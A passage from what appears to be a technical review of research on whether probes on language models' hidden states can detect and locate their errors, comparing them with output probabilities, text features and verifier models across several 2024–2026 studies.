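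$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{verifier}}$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ on separate validation data. On self-consistent errors, the method raised the AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when training and test questions came from the same dataset. It probably helps because models seldom share these errors. A false association that leads one model to treat an answer as familiar is often missing from the other. On questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

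A probe on Qwen2.5 7B's own hidden states detected the model's self-consistent errors in science with an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier alone | Both combined | Weight on the verifier ($\lambda$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

A 3-billion-parameter model from another family detects these errors almost as well as the model that made them. The original probe may therefore rely mostly on information that any model could extract from the question and answer. Ashuach and colleagues likewise found that self-probes had no general advantage on full test sets. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best weight on the original model's own probe was zero. The large verifiers may do well because they can answer more of the questions correctly, in which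 case the method is closer to checking answers with a more accurate model than to detecting the first model's internal representation of its error.

### When the model's verdict conflicts with the truth

A model usually endorses its right answers and rejects at least some of its wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness could learn to predict the model's self-judgement instead. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates the two by sorting answers into four groups, according to whether each answer is right and whether the model endorses it. The table gives a symbol for the average hidden state in each group.

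| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | $\mu_{\text{right,yes}}$ | $\mu_{\text{right,no}}$ |
| **Wrong answer** | $\mu_{\text{wrong,yes}}$ | $\mu_{\text{wrong,no}}$ |

Whether a probe detects correctness or the model's own judgement, it should score right answers that the model endorses above wrong answers that the model rejects. The two hypotheses can be distinguished by cases where the model misjudges its answer. A correctness probe should score right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses, and a self-judgement probe should do the opposite.

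Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a character. Each model gave eight answers per question. Lu kept questions with both right and wrong answers, picked one of each, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. The pair stayed in the sample only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of the answer, which came before the request for a verdict.

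Lu then defined three directions from the cell averages:

$$W_{\text{mix}} = \mu_{\text{right,yes}} - \mu_{\text{wrong,no}}$$

$$W_{\text{self}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{\text{right,yes}} - \mu_{\text{right,no}}) + (\mu_{\text{wrong,yes}} - \mu_{\text{wrong,no}})\big]$$

$$W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{\text{right,yes}} - \mu_{\text{wrong,yes}}) + (\mu_{\text{right,no}} - \mu_{\text{wrong,no}})\big]$$

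The self-judgement direction compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and the correctness direction does the reverse. The mixed direction is their sum. The difference between the two conflict cells, $\mu_{\text{wrong,yes}} - \mu_{\text{right,no}}$, equals $W_{\text{self}} - W_{\text{correct}}$. The average gap between their scores on the mixed direction is therefore

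$$(W_{\text{self}} + W_{\text{correct}}) \cdot (W_{\text{self}} - W_{\text{correct}}) = \lVert W_{\text{self}} \rVert^2 - \lVert W_{\text{correct}} \rVert^2$$

If self-judgement shifts the hidden state more than correctness does, the mixed direction gives wrong but endorsed answers the higher average score.

The mixed direction usually favoured the wrong but endorsed answers, including when Lu applied a direction from one kind of question to the other. It did so in 256 of 280 combinations of model, layer and transfer. Another direction was computed only from correctness labels, as the difference between the average right and the average wrong answer. In all eight transfers between mathematics and films, it also ranked wrong but endorsed answers above right but rejected ones, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. Each question contributed one right and one wrong answer to the averages, so this direction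 did not simply reflect which questions were difficult.

Across domains, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's verdict on conflict cases with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.167 to 0.441, below chance in every transfer. Within a single domain, it was above chance only for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, at 0.693. Both directions showed the same pattern on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

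### Why below chance does not mean no information

An AUROC below 0.5 on conflict cases, where the model rejects a right answer or endorses a wrong one, is weaker evidence against a probe detecting correctness than it seems, because of how those cases are selected. Suppose a hidden state contains a noisy estimate of correctness that has an AUROC of 0.80 over all answers, and the model says "yes" whenever the estimate is positive. Every right answer it rejects then has a negative estimate and every wrong answer it endorses has a positive one, so the estimate's AUROC on the conflict cases alone would be exactly zero. The conflict test therefore shows that a probe uses the same evidence as the model's verdict, but that evidence may still be related to correctness.

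Lu's analysis of all four cells is more informative. It compares answers to the same question and estimates how correctness and the verdict each affect a direction's score when the other is held fixed. For the correctness direction after transfer, the coefficients were 0.10 to 0.23 for correctness and 0.35 to 0.69 for the verdict. The correctness coefficients were small but reliably above zero in all eight transfers. Hidden states thus contain some information about correctness beyond what is in the verdict, but these directions mostly follow the verdict.

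Lu notes that the sample cannot show how common conflicts are in ordinary use, because it contains only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and only decisive verdicts. No model tested has more than 14 billion parameters. A more flexible probe trained for one task might separate correctness from self-judgement better than the directions used here, which are simple differences of averages. A model's "yes" may also reflect familiarity or a general tendency to agree, as well as an assessment of the answer. Qwen2.5 7B endorsed 75% of its wrong mathematics answers in the sample, while Llama 3.1 8B rejected 67% of its right answers about films.

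### Are confident errors encoded?

Hidden states contain some information about confident errors. Probes trained to detect such errors beat chance in every study that reports their AUROCs, including on financial answers where the errors were compared with equally confident right answers. But much of what the probes detect is about the question, or is also available from another model's hidden states. Only Lu's analysis holds both the question and the verdict fixed, and the remaining correctness signal is small.

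These results also give little support to the idea that models represent success better than failure, because a probe that cannot tell confident errors from confident right answers identifies neither. The hidden states show more clearly whether the model is using something it learned and whether it will keep its answer. Both usually accompany correct answers, which is why probes for them predict correctness well on ordinary test sets.

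Better probes may still be possible, since most of the evidence comes from short factual answers and from linear or small-network probes on models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. One possible approach is that of Sun and colleagues, whose arithmetic probes test for a specific conflict between two results instead of a general sign of doubt.

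## How much of the signal can be read without internal access?

Most of the signal can usually be read without internal access. In studies that make the comparison, detectors based on a model's output probabilities, the text of its answer, or a second model's reading of that text often catch errors about as well as a probe on the model's hidden states. Adding hidden states to these detectors still helps, but by much less than the probe's own AUROC suggests.

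A model computes its output probabilities from its last hidden state, so if those probabilities predict errors as well as a probe does, the hidden state contains information about the errors, but that information can be read without internal access. If the text alone predicts errors as well as the probe, the probe's success is no evidence that the hidden state contains information about the model's errors beyond what the text provides.

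### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a case in which a model's visible answer gives no information about whether it is right. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single edit, such as a reversed claim or a swapped name, made the other half invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it was wrong on exactly the invalid conclusions, and a probe that detects invalid conclusions also detects the model's errors.

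The conclusions came from 30 logical structures. With each structure held out in turn, a linear probe trained on the other 29 reached an AUROC of 0.964 on the held-out one. Results like this are usually cited as evidence that models contain information that their outputs don't reveal.

But most of the signal was already in the model's output. In this test the model answers YES whenever the margin between its scores for the two words, known as logits,

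$$m = \text{logit}(\text{YES}) - \text{logit}(\text{NO})$$

is above zero. Used as a score, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, which is 83% of the probe's advantage over chance. Valid conclusions tended to have higher margins than invalid ones, but every margin was positive, and the average lay 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Adding a constant to all scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, yet it can reduce accuracy to that of a coin flip.

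Villuri and colleagues repaired this with one number. They replaced the threshold of zero with about 2.93, chosen each time without the structure under test, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. That is about as high as the margin allows. If the scores of valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, then

$$\text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

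which gives 80% for the margin and 90% for the probe. The probe's actual accuracy was 89.8%. The misplaced threshold therefore accounts for about 31 of the 40 points between the model's answers and the probe, and internal access for the other nine.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect as the new threshold. The examples moved the average margin to almost zero and raised accuracy to 82%, while the AUROC of the margin barely changed.

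The repair needs some knowledge of the test set. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked just as well, but only because half the conclusions were valid. A threshold fitted to one prompt wording was also less accurate on others, at 63% to 75% where the margins had shifted most.

The probe's AUROC of 0.964 also overstates how much logical information the hidden states contain. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, presumably because many edited conclusions sound implausible. For invalid conclusions that kept the same words but swapped their roles, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the hidden states do reflect some checking of the conclusion against the premises.

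In larger models of the same family, the probe adds very little. The margin had an AUROC of 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.980 in the 8-billion one, compared with 0.989 for the probe in both. The 4-billion model made 82 errors. Following the probe instead of the model's answers would have corrected 52 of them and introduced 30 new ones.

### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Comparing the margin with the probe can show why a model's answers are uninformative. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

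| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Ranks well | Ranks well | Move the threshold |
| Concealment | Near chance | Ranks well | Read the hidden state |
| Absence | Low | About as low | None, as there is nothing to recover |

The logic task mostly shows miscalibration, with a little concealment. To test whether the method can also detect absence, the researchers built a maze task. An ant makes several moves on a grid, and the model must say whether a stated final position is correct. The wrong positions are the true endpoints of other move sequences, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct.

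The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES to everything. On sequences of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This supports the positive results elsewhere, because it shows that the probes do not produce a strong signal in every case where a model fails.

On sequences of two or three moves, the output margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the margin's advantage over chance was less than half the probe's. The benefit of internal access therefore depends on the task, and the logic results do not establish a general rule.

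### Errors that show in the text

In most studies of failure prediction, the model writes an answer instead of choosing between two words, and the answer may look wrong. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions and had two other language models grade them. A classifier using ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, reached an AUROC of 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading. The hidden-state probe reached 0.818, and combining the two gave no improvement.

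The models mostly failed by writing fragments or incomplete conclusions, which any reader would notice. Features of the visible text would probably predict failures less well for a model that writes complete but false sentences. The hidden states also reflect the text, so the probe's lower score suggests that it generalised poorly, not that the states lacked the information.

The grading method matters too. With keyword-overlap grading instead, the probe reached 0.856 and the visible features 0.870. Keyword overlap depends partly on wording, so a probe can predict these grades by detecting wording, even on new data. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds a similar problem in hallucination detection, where response length alone often matches or beats more sophisticated methods.

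### What remains after controlling for confidence

Output probabilities also compare well with internal probes on factual questions. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 trivia questions. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the average probability of the answer's tokens detected errors better than a probe did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for the average probability and 0.671 for the probe. Each probe was trained on only about 400 questions, so more data might narrow the gap. Before the model had produced an answer, when there were no token probabilities to average, the Qwen probe's AUROC was 0.630.

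Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, makes the comparison for every token. The quantity to predict is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. On GPT-2 small, a linear probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. Some correlation is inevitable, because a model that spreads its probability over many tokens usually has a higher loss. Carmichael therefore used regression to subtract from both the probe's score $s$ and the loss $\ell$ whatever the highest next-token probability and the length of the hidden state could predict, and correlated the remainders:

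$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \operatorname{corr}(s - \hat{s},\; \ell - \hat{\ell})$$

This lowered the correlation to 0.289. Across 14 models, the control removed 60% of the correlation on average. When Carmichael also controlled for the entropy of the next-token probabilities, the correlation for GPT-2 small fell further, to 0.211. For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation fell from 0.650 to 0.240 with the first control and to 0.103 with both.

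In some models, little signal remains even with the weaker control. Carmichael treats values up to 0.15 as too low to be a usable signal.

| Model | Correlation after controlling for confidence |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.263 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.105 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 |

Reading other layers or using non-linear probes did not restore the signal to the level found in the other models. Carmichael attributes the loss mainly to architecture. The Pythia models share their training data and most of their training settings, and the two that lost the signal are the only sizes with 24 layers and 16 attention heads.

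Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same width. The signal also fluctuates during training. In Pythia 1.4B, it was 0.314 early on, fell to 0.113, rose to 0.214 and ended at 0.106. In Pythia 1B, it fell to 0.134 before recovering. The difference between the finished models may therefore partly reflect when training stopped.

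The remaining signal has had little practical value so far. Carmichael applied probes trained on Wikipedia text to three question-answering tests and flagged the 20% of answers that looked worst. In seven of nine combinations of model and test, the probe caught errors that confidence had missed at the same flag rate, and these made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors. Random flagging would also catch some of these errors. If confidence catches 35% of all errors, randomly flagging 20% of answers would catch another $0.20 \times 0.65$, or 13%. For GPT-2 small on ordinary text, Carmichael estimated that random flagging would catch 13.0%, compared with 14.9% for the probe. On fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, the probes' AUROCs were between 0.499 and 0.568.

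### What hidden states add to everything else

A fair test of whether internal access helps compares it with a detector that uses all the outside information at once. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the prompt, the answer's content and format, its token probabilities and the agreement among repeated samples, then added the score from a probe on the model's hidden states. They tested two models on two cybersecurity tasks. The first was recalling the catalogue code of an attack technique or software weakness, where inventing a code counted as an error, and the second was a multiple-choice exam. The last column shows how much of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC was closed by adding the probe's score.

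| Model and task | Outside information | Hidden state alone | Both | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, codes | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, codes | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, exam | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 17% |

The probe looks most impressive on the codes, where it adds the least over text in absolute terms. A text classifier does so well there partly because the same invented codes can appear in both the training and test data, so it can memorise them. The measured gain also depends on how much outside information the baseline includes. On the exam questions, the hidden states seemed to add 0.060 before the baseline included Llama's explanations of its answers, and 0.039 afterwards.

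Hidden states can also offer only a small gain over simple features of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that they improved the accuracy of predicting correctness by at most three percentage points.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a larger gain. The study sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions and measured how often a score ranked a right answer above a wrong one to the same question, which rules out question difficulty as an explanation. In all three models tested, a linear probe did better than the answer's probability and the model's true-or-false judgement. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it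 in 1,000 attempts.

However, the probe had the advantage of training on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, such as who wrote a book or who married a person, while the output scores used no training. Some of the 40% may come from the probe learning what right answers to such questions look like. A trained combination of output scores, like that of Li and colleagues, would be a fairer comparison.

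### A second model that only reads

Probes can work even on a model that did not write the answer. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had an "observer" model process the source text, the question and the finished response without generating any text. They applied a linear probe to the observer's average hidden state over the response, at a middle layer, to predict whether the response contained anything the source did not support.

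The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 responses from the RAGTruth benchmark and tested it on 2,700 others. The AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 across four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The responses came from six models, including GPT-4, whose hidden states outsiders cannot read. Leaving a model's responses out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

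A detector can score well on RAGTruth merely by recognising the task, as Dubanowska and colleagues showed, but this explains only part of the result. For the largest observer, AUROC averaged 0.859 when computed separately for each task and 0.857 when computed separately for each generating model. It may be lower with both task and model held fixed. Response length matters little, since comparing only responses of similar length gave 0.881.

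In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) obtained best AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84 on the same benchmark with seven reader models. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, did almost as well as the largest. Their detector also used the score of a separate hallucination checker, so the readers' internal signals do not account for all of this performance.

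Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the observers directly whether each response contained unsupported content. The observers' verdicts had AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, although a better prompt might have raised them. The observers therefore show a gap between hidden states and stated verdicts when they judge text that other models wrote. Researchers often cite the same kind of gap as evidence that a model knows about its own errors.

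### From a successful probe to self-knowledge

The observer results show that a probe that predicts a model's errors from its hidden states is enough to conclude that the model has information about its own failures only if a capable reader could not get the same information from the text. Otherwise, the model may just be grading its own answer, as the observer does.

Rathmayr and colleagues did not compare the generating model's hidden states with an observer's on the same responses and labels, so that test is still needed. Ashuach and colleagues made a similar comparison using only the question and found a small advantage for the model's own states on factual questions and none in mathematics.

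Both models may represent the information, so an observer's success does not show that the generating model lacks it. RAGTruth makes the observer's task easier by supplying the source. On a trivia question with no source, the observer would need to have learned the fact in training. Before the answer is generated, there is no response to read, so a pre-answer probe can be compared only with predictions made from the question.

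The output probabilities may also lack some information about the attempt. In Kirin's comparison of attempts at the same logic question, output probabilities and question features ranked only 52% of pairs correctly, far fewer than the probe or a classifier that read the text.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* offers a reason to expect a model's hidden states to encode whether it will refuse a question, but not necessarily whether its answer is correct. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so the hidden states must contain that decision. Correctness also depends on the world, and nothing requires the model to represent it.

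## Can internal signals show how or where a model fails?

Internal signals show only roughly how a model fails, and they are worse at showing where. Probes can separate some kinds of error, mainly by whether the model has settled on an answer. But no single probe has yet been more accurate than a rule based only on a reasoning chain's length at locating the step that ruins the chain. In robots, internal features can reveal within a few dozen steps that a run has gone wrong, but usually not what kind of failure it is.

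### Error types from repeated answers

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) provided the first broad evidence that hidden states contain information about the kind of error. Orgad and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, and first asked which token a probe should read. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may write a long sentence in which only the word "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. They used a language model to find these exact answer tokens and trained linear probes on the hidden states there. For the chat version of Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for probes at the last token of the reply. But for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the gain on trivia was only 0.02.

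To define types of error, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. For each pattern, they trained a probe on the hidden states of the model's greedy answer to distinguish that pattern from the others.

| Pattern in the 30 answers | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Refuses at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
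| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 0.61–0.68 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that hidden states encode fine-grained information about errors. But the probes do best on refusals, on questions the model usually gets right, and on questions where it guesses differently each time. They do much worse on the repeated wrong answers that an overseer most needs to catch. Each question's error type is also based on all 30 answers to it, so a probe could predict the type from the question alone, without any information about what went wrong in a particular answer.

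One of their experiments used the correctness probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question, which improved accuracy on trivia, mathematics and a pronoun-resolution test. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some patterns of answers, including the one where the model mostly gave the same wrong answer but sometimes the right one. Part of that gain follows from how the pattern is defined. If the same wrong answer makes up at least half the samples, a majority vote always fails, so any method that sometimes picks another answer can only do better.

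A probe trained on one dataset usually scored an AUROC above 0.5 on another, but it rarely did better than the model's output probabilities unless the two datasets needed similar skills. This comparison favors the probes, because the researchers replaced every AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value.

### Three ways for a reasoning attempt to fail

To find where an attempt went wrong, which sampling whole answers cannot show, researchers can restart the model from several points along the attempt and measure how often it still reaches the right answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to two Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model made 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems. The smaller model got 20% of its attempts wrong, and the larger got 17% wrong.

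The researchers divided each wrong attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. At about 60% of the steps, they had the model continue 8 or 16 times and recorded the share of continuations that ended in the right answer, $\hat{p}_t$. This share can fall and then rise again if the model notices a mistake. They therefore used the best share at the current point or any later one:

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \geq t} \hat{p}_{t'}$$

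An attempt counts as lost from the first point where $V_t^*$ is 10% or less. Suppose that continuations succeed 50% of the time from the bare problem, and 25%, 38%, 0% and 0% of the time after each of the next four steps. The values of $V_t^*$ are then 50%, 38%, 38%, 0% and 0%. Step 3 is the fatal step, and the dip after step 1 doesn't count because the attempt recovered. In a real attempt, the fatal step might be one where the model makes a sign error that it never corrects.

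This gives three types of failure. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

| Type | When the attempt is lost | Share of wrong attempts, 4B | Share of wrong attempts, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | From the start | 56% | 53% |
| Fatal step | Partway through | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | Never | 5% | 9% |

A retry may well fix a near miss or an attempt with a fatal step, but probably not a capability gap. But the label depends on the test procedure. Each continuation could use at most 4,096 tokens, compared with about 16,000 for the original attempts, so some problems may count as capability gaps only because the continuations ran out of tokens.

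### Which failures a correctness probe misses

Restarting a model hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Subhnil and colleagues tested whether they could identify the type of failure directly from hidden states. Their main probe, the confidence probe, is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of every step so far. They trained it only on whether the final answer was right.

The probe detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier based on eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance that the probe would have to beat this classifier by at least 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and it fell short of that margin for both models.

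They then counted a failure as missed if the probe gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of failure | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Fatal step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The high miss rates come partly from the cutoff. When more than 80% of attempts are right, a well-calibrated probe seldom rates an attempt as more likely wrong than right. A stricter cutoff would catch more failures of every type, but the cutoff does not explain why the probe misses some types more often than others. When a fatal-step failure and a near miss from the larger model were compared at random, the probe rated the fatal-step failure as more likely to be right 76% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for the problem's difficulty, the length of the attempt, the position of the answer and the value of $V_0^*$, the probe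 still missed fatal-step failures more often, by 12.5 percentage points in the larger model and 3.7 in the smaller.

One explanation is that the probe detects whether the model has settled on an answer. At the end of a near miss, more than 10% of continuations from the same reasoning still reach the right answer, so the outcome is unsettled. After a fatal step, almost every continuation fails. If this explanation is right, the probe has the same weakness as probes that miss confident errors on factual questions. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure the text classifier's miss rates by type, so the pattern may also be visible in the text.

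A second, "combined" probe on the same hidden states tended to score near misses above fatal-step failures, the reverse of the confidence probe. For wrong attempts, the researchers trained it on the success rates of the continuations instead of the final result. In the larger model, it scored a random fatal-step failure above a random near miss 40% of the time, compared with 76% for the confidence probe. In the smaller model, the figures were 36% and 67%.

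Subhnil and colleagues think the training target produces this reversal. By definition, a near miss has a higher success rate at its last tested point, so a probe trained on these rates learns to score it higher. The two probes also differ in how they weight steps, their training schedule and whether they can look ahead in the attempt, so the experiment can't show which difference causes the reversal. Whatever the cause, a researcher can't infer from one probe's scores which kind of failure the model represents as worse.

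The hidden states may separate near misses from fatal-step failures well. A third probe, trained on success rates from only the attempts that were recoverable at the start, distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.91 in both models. Subhnil and colleagues regard this figure as a measure of how well the probe fits its target, because the target defines the two types. But the probe reached it on problems it had not seen in training, so the result shows that a probe can predict this distinction. It does not show that the probe needs internal access, because there is no text baseline for comparison.

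### Telling a capability gap from a fatal step

The confidence probe missed capability gaps and fatal-step failures about equally often, although only fatal-step failures are likely to benefit from a retry. Subhnil and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier to tell the two apart. Its inputs came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate the computation inside a layer instead of reconstructing a hidden state. The classifier predicted each problem's type from one finished wrong attempt.

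| Model | Sparse features | Hidden states | Best baseline without internal access | Gain from sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.667 | 0.580 | 0.618 | 0.049 |
| 8B | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.666 | 0.055 |

The baselines used the question, its difficulty, the text of the attempt and the model's token probabilities. The classifier's gain over them was 0.049 for the smaller model and 0.055 for the larger. Only the larger model's gain reached the 0.05 margin, but the difference between the two is too small to mean anything. Both gains are reliably above zero, and they rose to 0.065 and 0.083 when the researchers removed problems whose labels might be wrong.

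This is one of the few results in which sparse features do better than hidden states, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers passed both inputs through a procedure that sets negative numbers to zero. This loses nothing from sparse features, which are never negative, but discards much of a hidden state. The sparse input was also 40 to 64 times wider, and the researchers did not test hidden states randomly expanded to the same width.

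An AUROC of about 0.7 is modestly useful for deciding whether to retry, but only after another method has shown that the answer is wrong.

### Finding the fatal step

Fatal steps tend to come late. The median one lies 70% of the way through an attempt for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps $L$:

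$$\hat{t} = \text{round}\big(f \cdot (L-1)\big)$$

The researchers chose the fraction $f$ on other problems and counted a prediction as correct if it came within two steps of the labelled step. On 2,289 attempts by the smaller model, the rule was right 46.9% of the time. A probe that read the whole attempt, trained specifically to find the fatal step, was right 46.3% of the time and was less accurate than the rule in all ten training runs. For the larger model, they tested only a probe that predicts success rates. It was right 42.9% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

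Some results suggest that the probes detect something besides length. The trained probe and the length rule disagreed on about a third of attempts, and each was right on about half of these. Averaging five versions of the probe beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0). But with a different weighting of the training loss, the gain was 1.7 points and the interval included zero.

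The true result may be better than the measured one because the labels are noisy. If the true success rate at some point in an attempt is 20%, eight independent continuations will all fail about 17% of the time. When the researchers relabelled some of the same attempts with fewer continuations, 84 of 815 fatal-step failures changed type. A storage fault also meant that, for about half of the attempts, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. The researchers did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.

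For now, restarting the model from different points in an attempt locates failures better than probes do. A search that tested an average of 6.6 points per attempt came within two steps of the label 80.4% of the time. The search has an unfair advantage over the probes because it uses the same success rates that define the labels.

### Finding the failing step in an agent's log

Coding agents and other multi-step systems leave long logs, and an engineer may want to know which step caused a run to fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can find that step. It used Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed runs, each labeled with the earliest step whose error caused the failure. The researchers ran the logs through seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A linear probe scored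 the hidden state at the end of each step, and the highest-scoring step was the prediction.

| Method | Short logs (9 steps on average) | Long logs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the small model, best of three prompts | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe on the small model | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Asking one of five larger commercial models | 43–52% | 25–39% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the small models contain information about which step failed but don't report it. They used labelled training logs to find attention heads (the parts of a model that draw information from earlier tokens) that tended to focus on the failing step. They then fed the step these heads focused on most into other heads that help write the answer. This raised the small models' accuracy to 22–38% on short logs, so the information was present in a form the models could use.

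The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled logs, while the prompted models received no training. Zheng and colleagues also don't report a baseline that uses only a step's position in the log. If mistakes tend to occur early or late in these logs, a probe could learn that pattern, as the length rule did for mathematics. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so the probes found the failing step in five to eight of the long ones.

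These probes also use the hidden states of a model that processes the failed agent's log, not those of the agent itself. They diagnose failures after the fact, which can also be done by prompting a stronger model with the log. The best commercial models found the failing step more often than any of the probes did, without any access to hidden states.

### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

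Even a probe that detects a mistake perfectly may not predict whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems that take two to four steps, with the earlier steps already filled in. In some versions, they made an earlier result wrong, for example by adding one to it or multiplying it by ten. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

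A linear probe distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUROC of at least 0.985 in every case, but its AUROC for predicting failure was between 0.47 and 0.53. Goel and colleagues describe this as a gap between what the model has encoded and what it does.

Both results can hold because the two tests compare different groups. The detection test compares corrupted problems with clean ones, while the failure test compares corrupted problems the model fails with corrupted problems it solves. A perfect corruption detector would give every corrupted problem the same high score, so its AUROC on the failure test would be 0.5 regardless of which problems the model fails. The researchers did not train a new probe to predict failure, so the result does not show that the hidden states lack information about it.

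The models' low accuracy makes prediction even harder. Without extended reasoning, they solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems. Suppose corruption lowers accuracy from 29% to 23%. In an equal mix of clean and corrupted problems, a perfect corruption detector would predict wrong final answers with an AUROC of only 0.54, because the model usually fails with or without corruption.

The definition of failure also limits the test. A corrupted problem counts as a failure only if the model gets it wrong but solved the clean version. As the formula is written, the comparison group includes problems that the model got wrong in both versions. These probably make up most of the group, so the test hardly measures whether a probe can tell wrong final answers from right ones.

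Much of the difference behind the near-perfect detection lies in the text itself, such as unusually large numbers, at least for one model. A probe on the average of that model's token vectors before the first layer, before any computation, already had an AUROC of about 0.91. The later layers do seem to add something more general, since the probe still detected each type of error with an AUROC above 0.91 when training excluded that type.

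Goel and colleagues also tried to correct the model's answers. When the probe signaled an error in Qwen2.5 3B, they had the model redo the suspect step. Across 65 problems, this corrected 21 answers but made 16 correct answers wrong. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest error score corrected four answers and made one correct answer wrong.

### Failure features in robots

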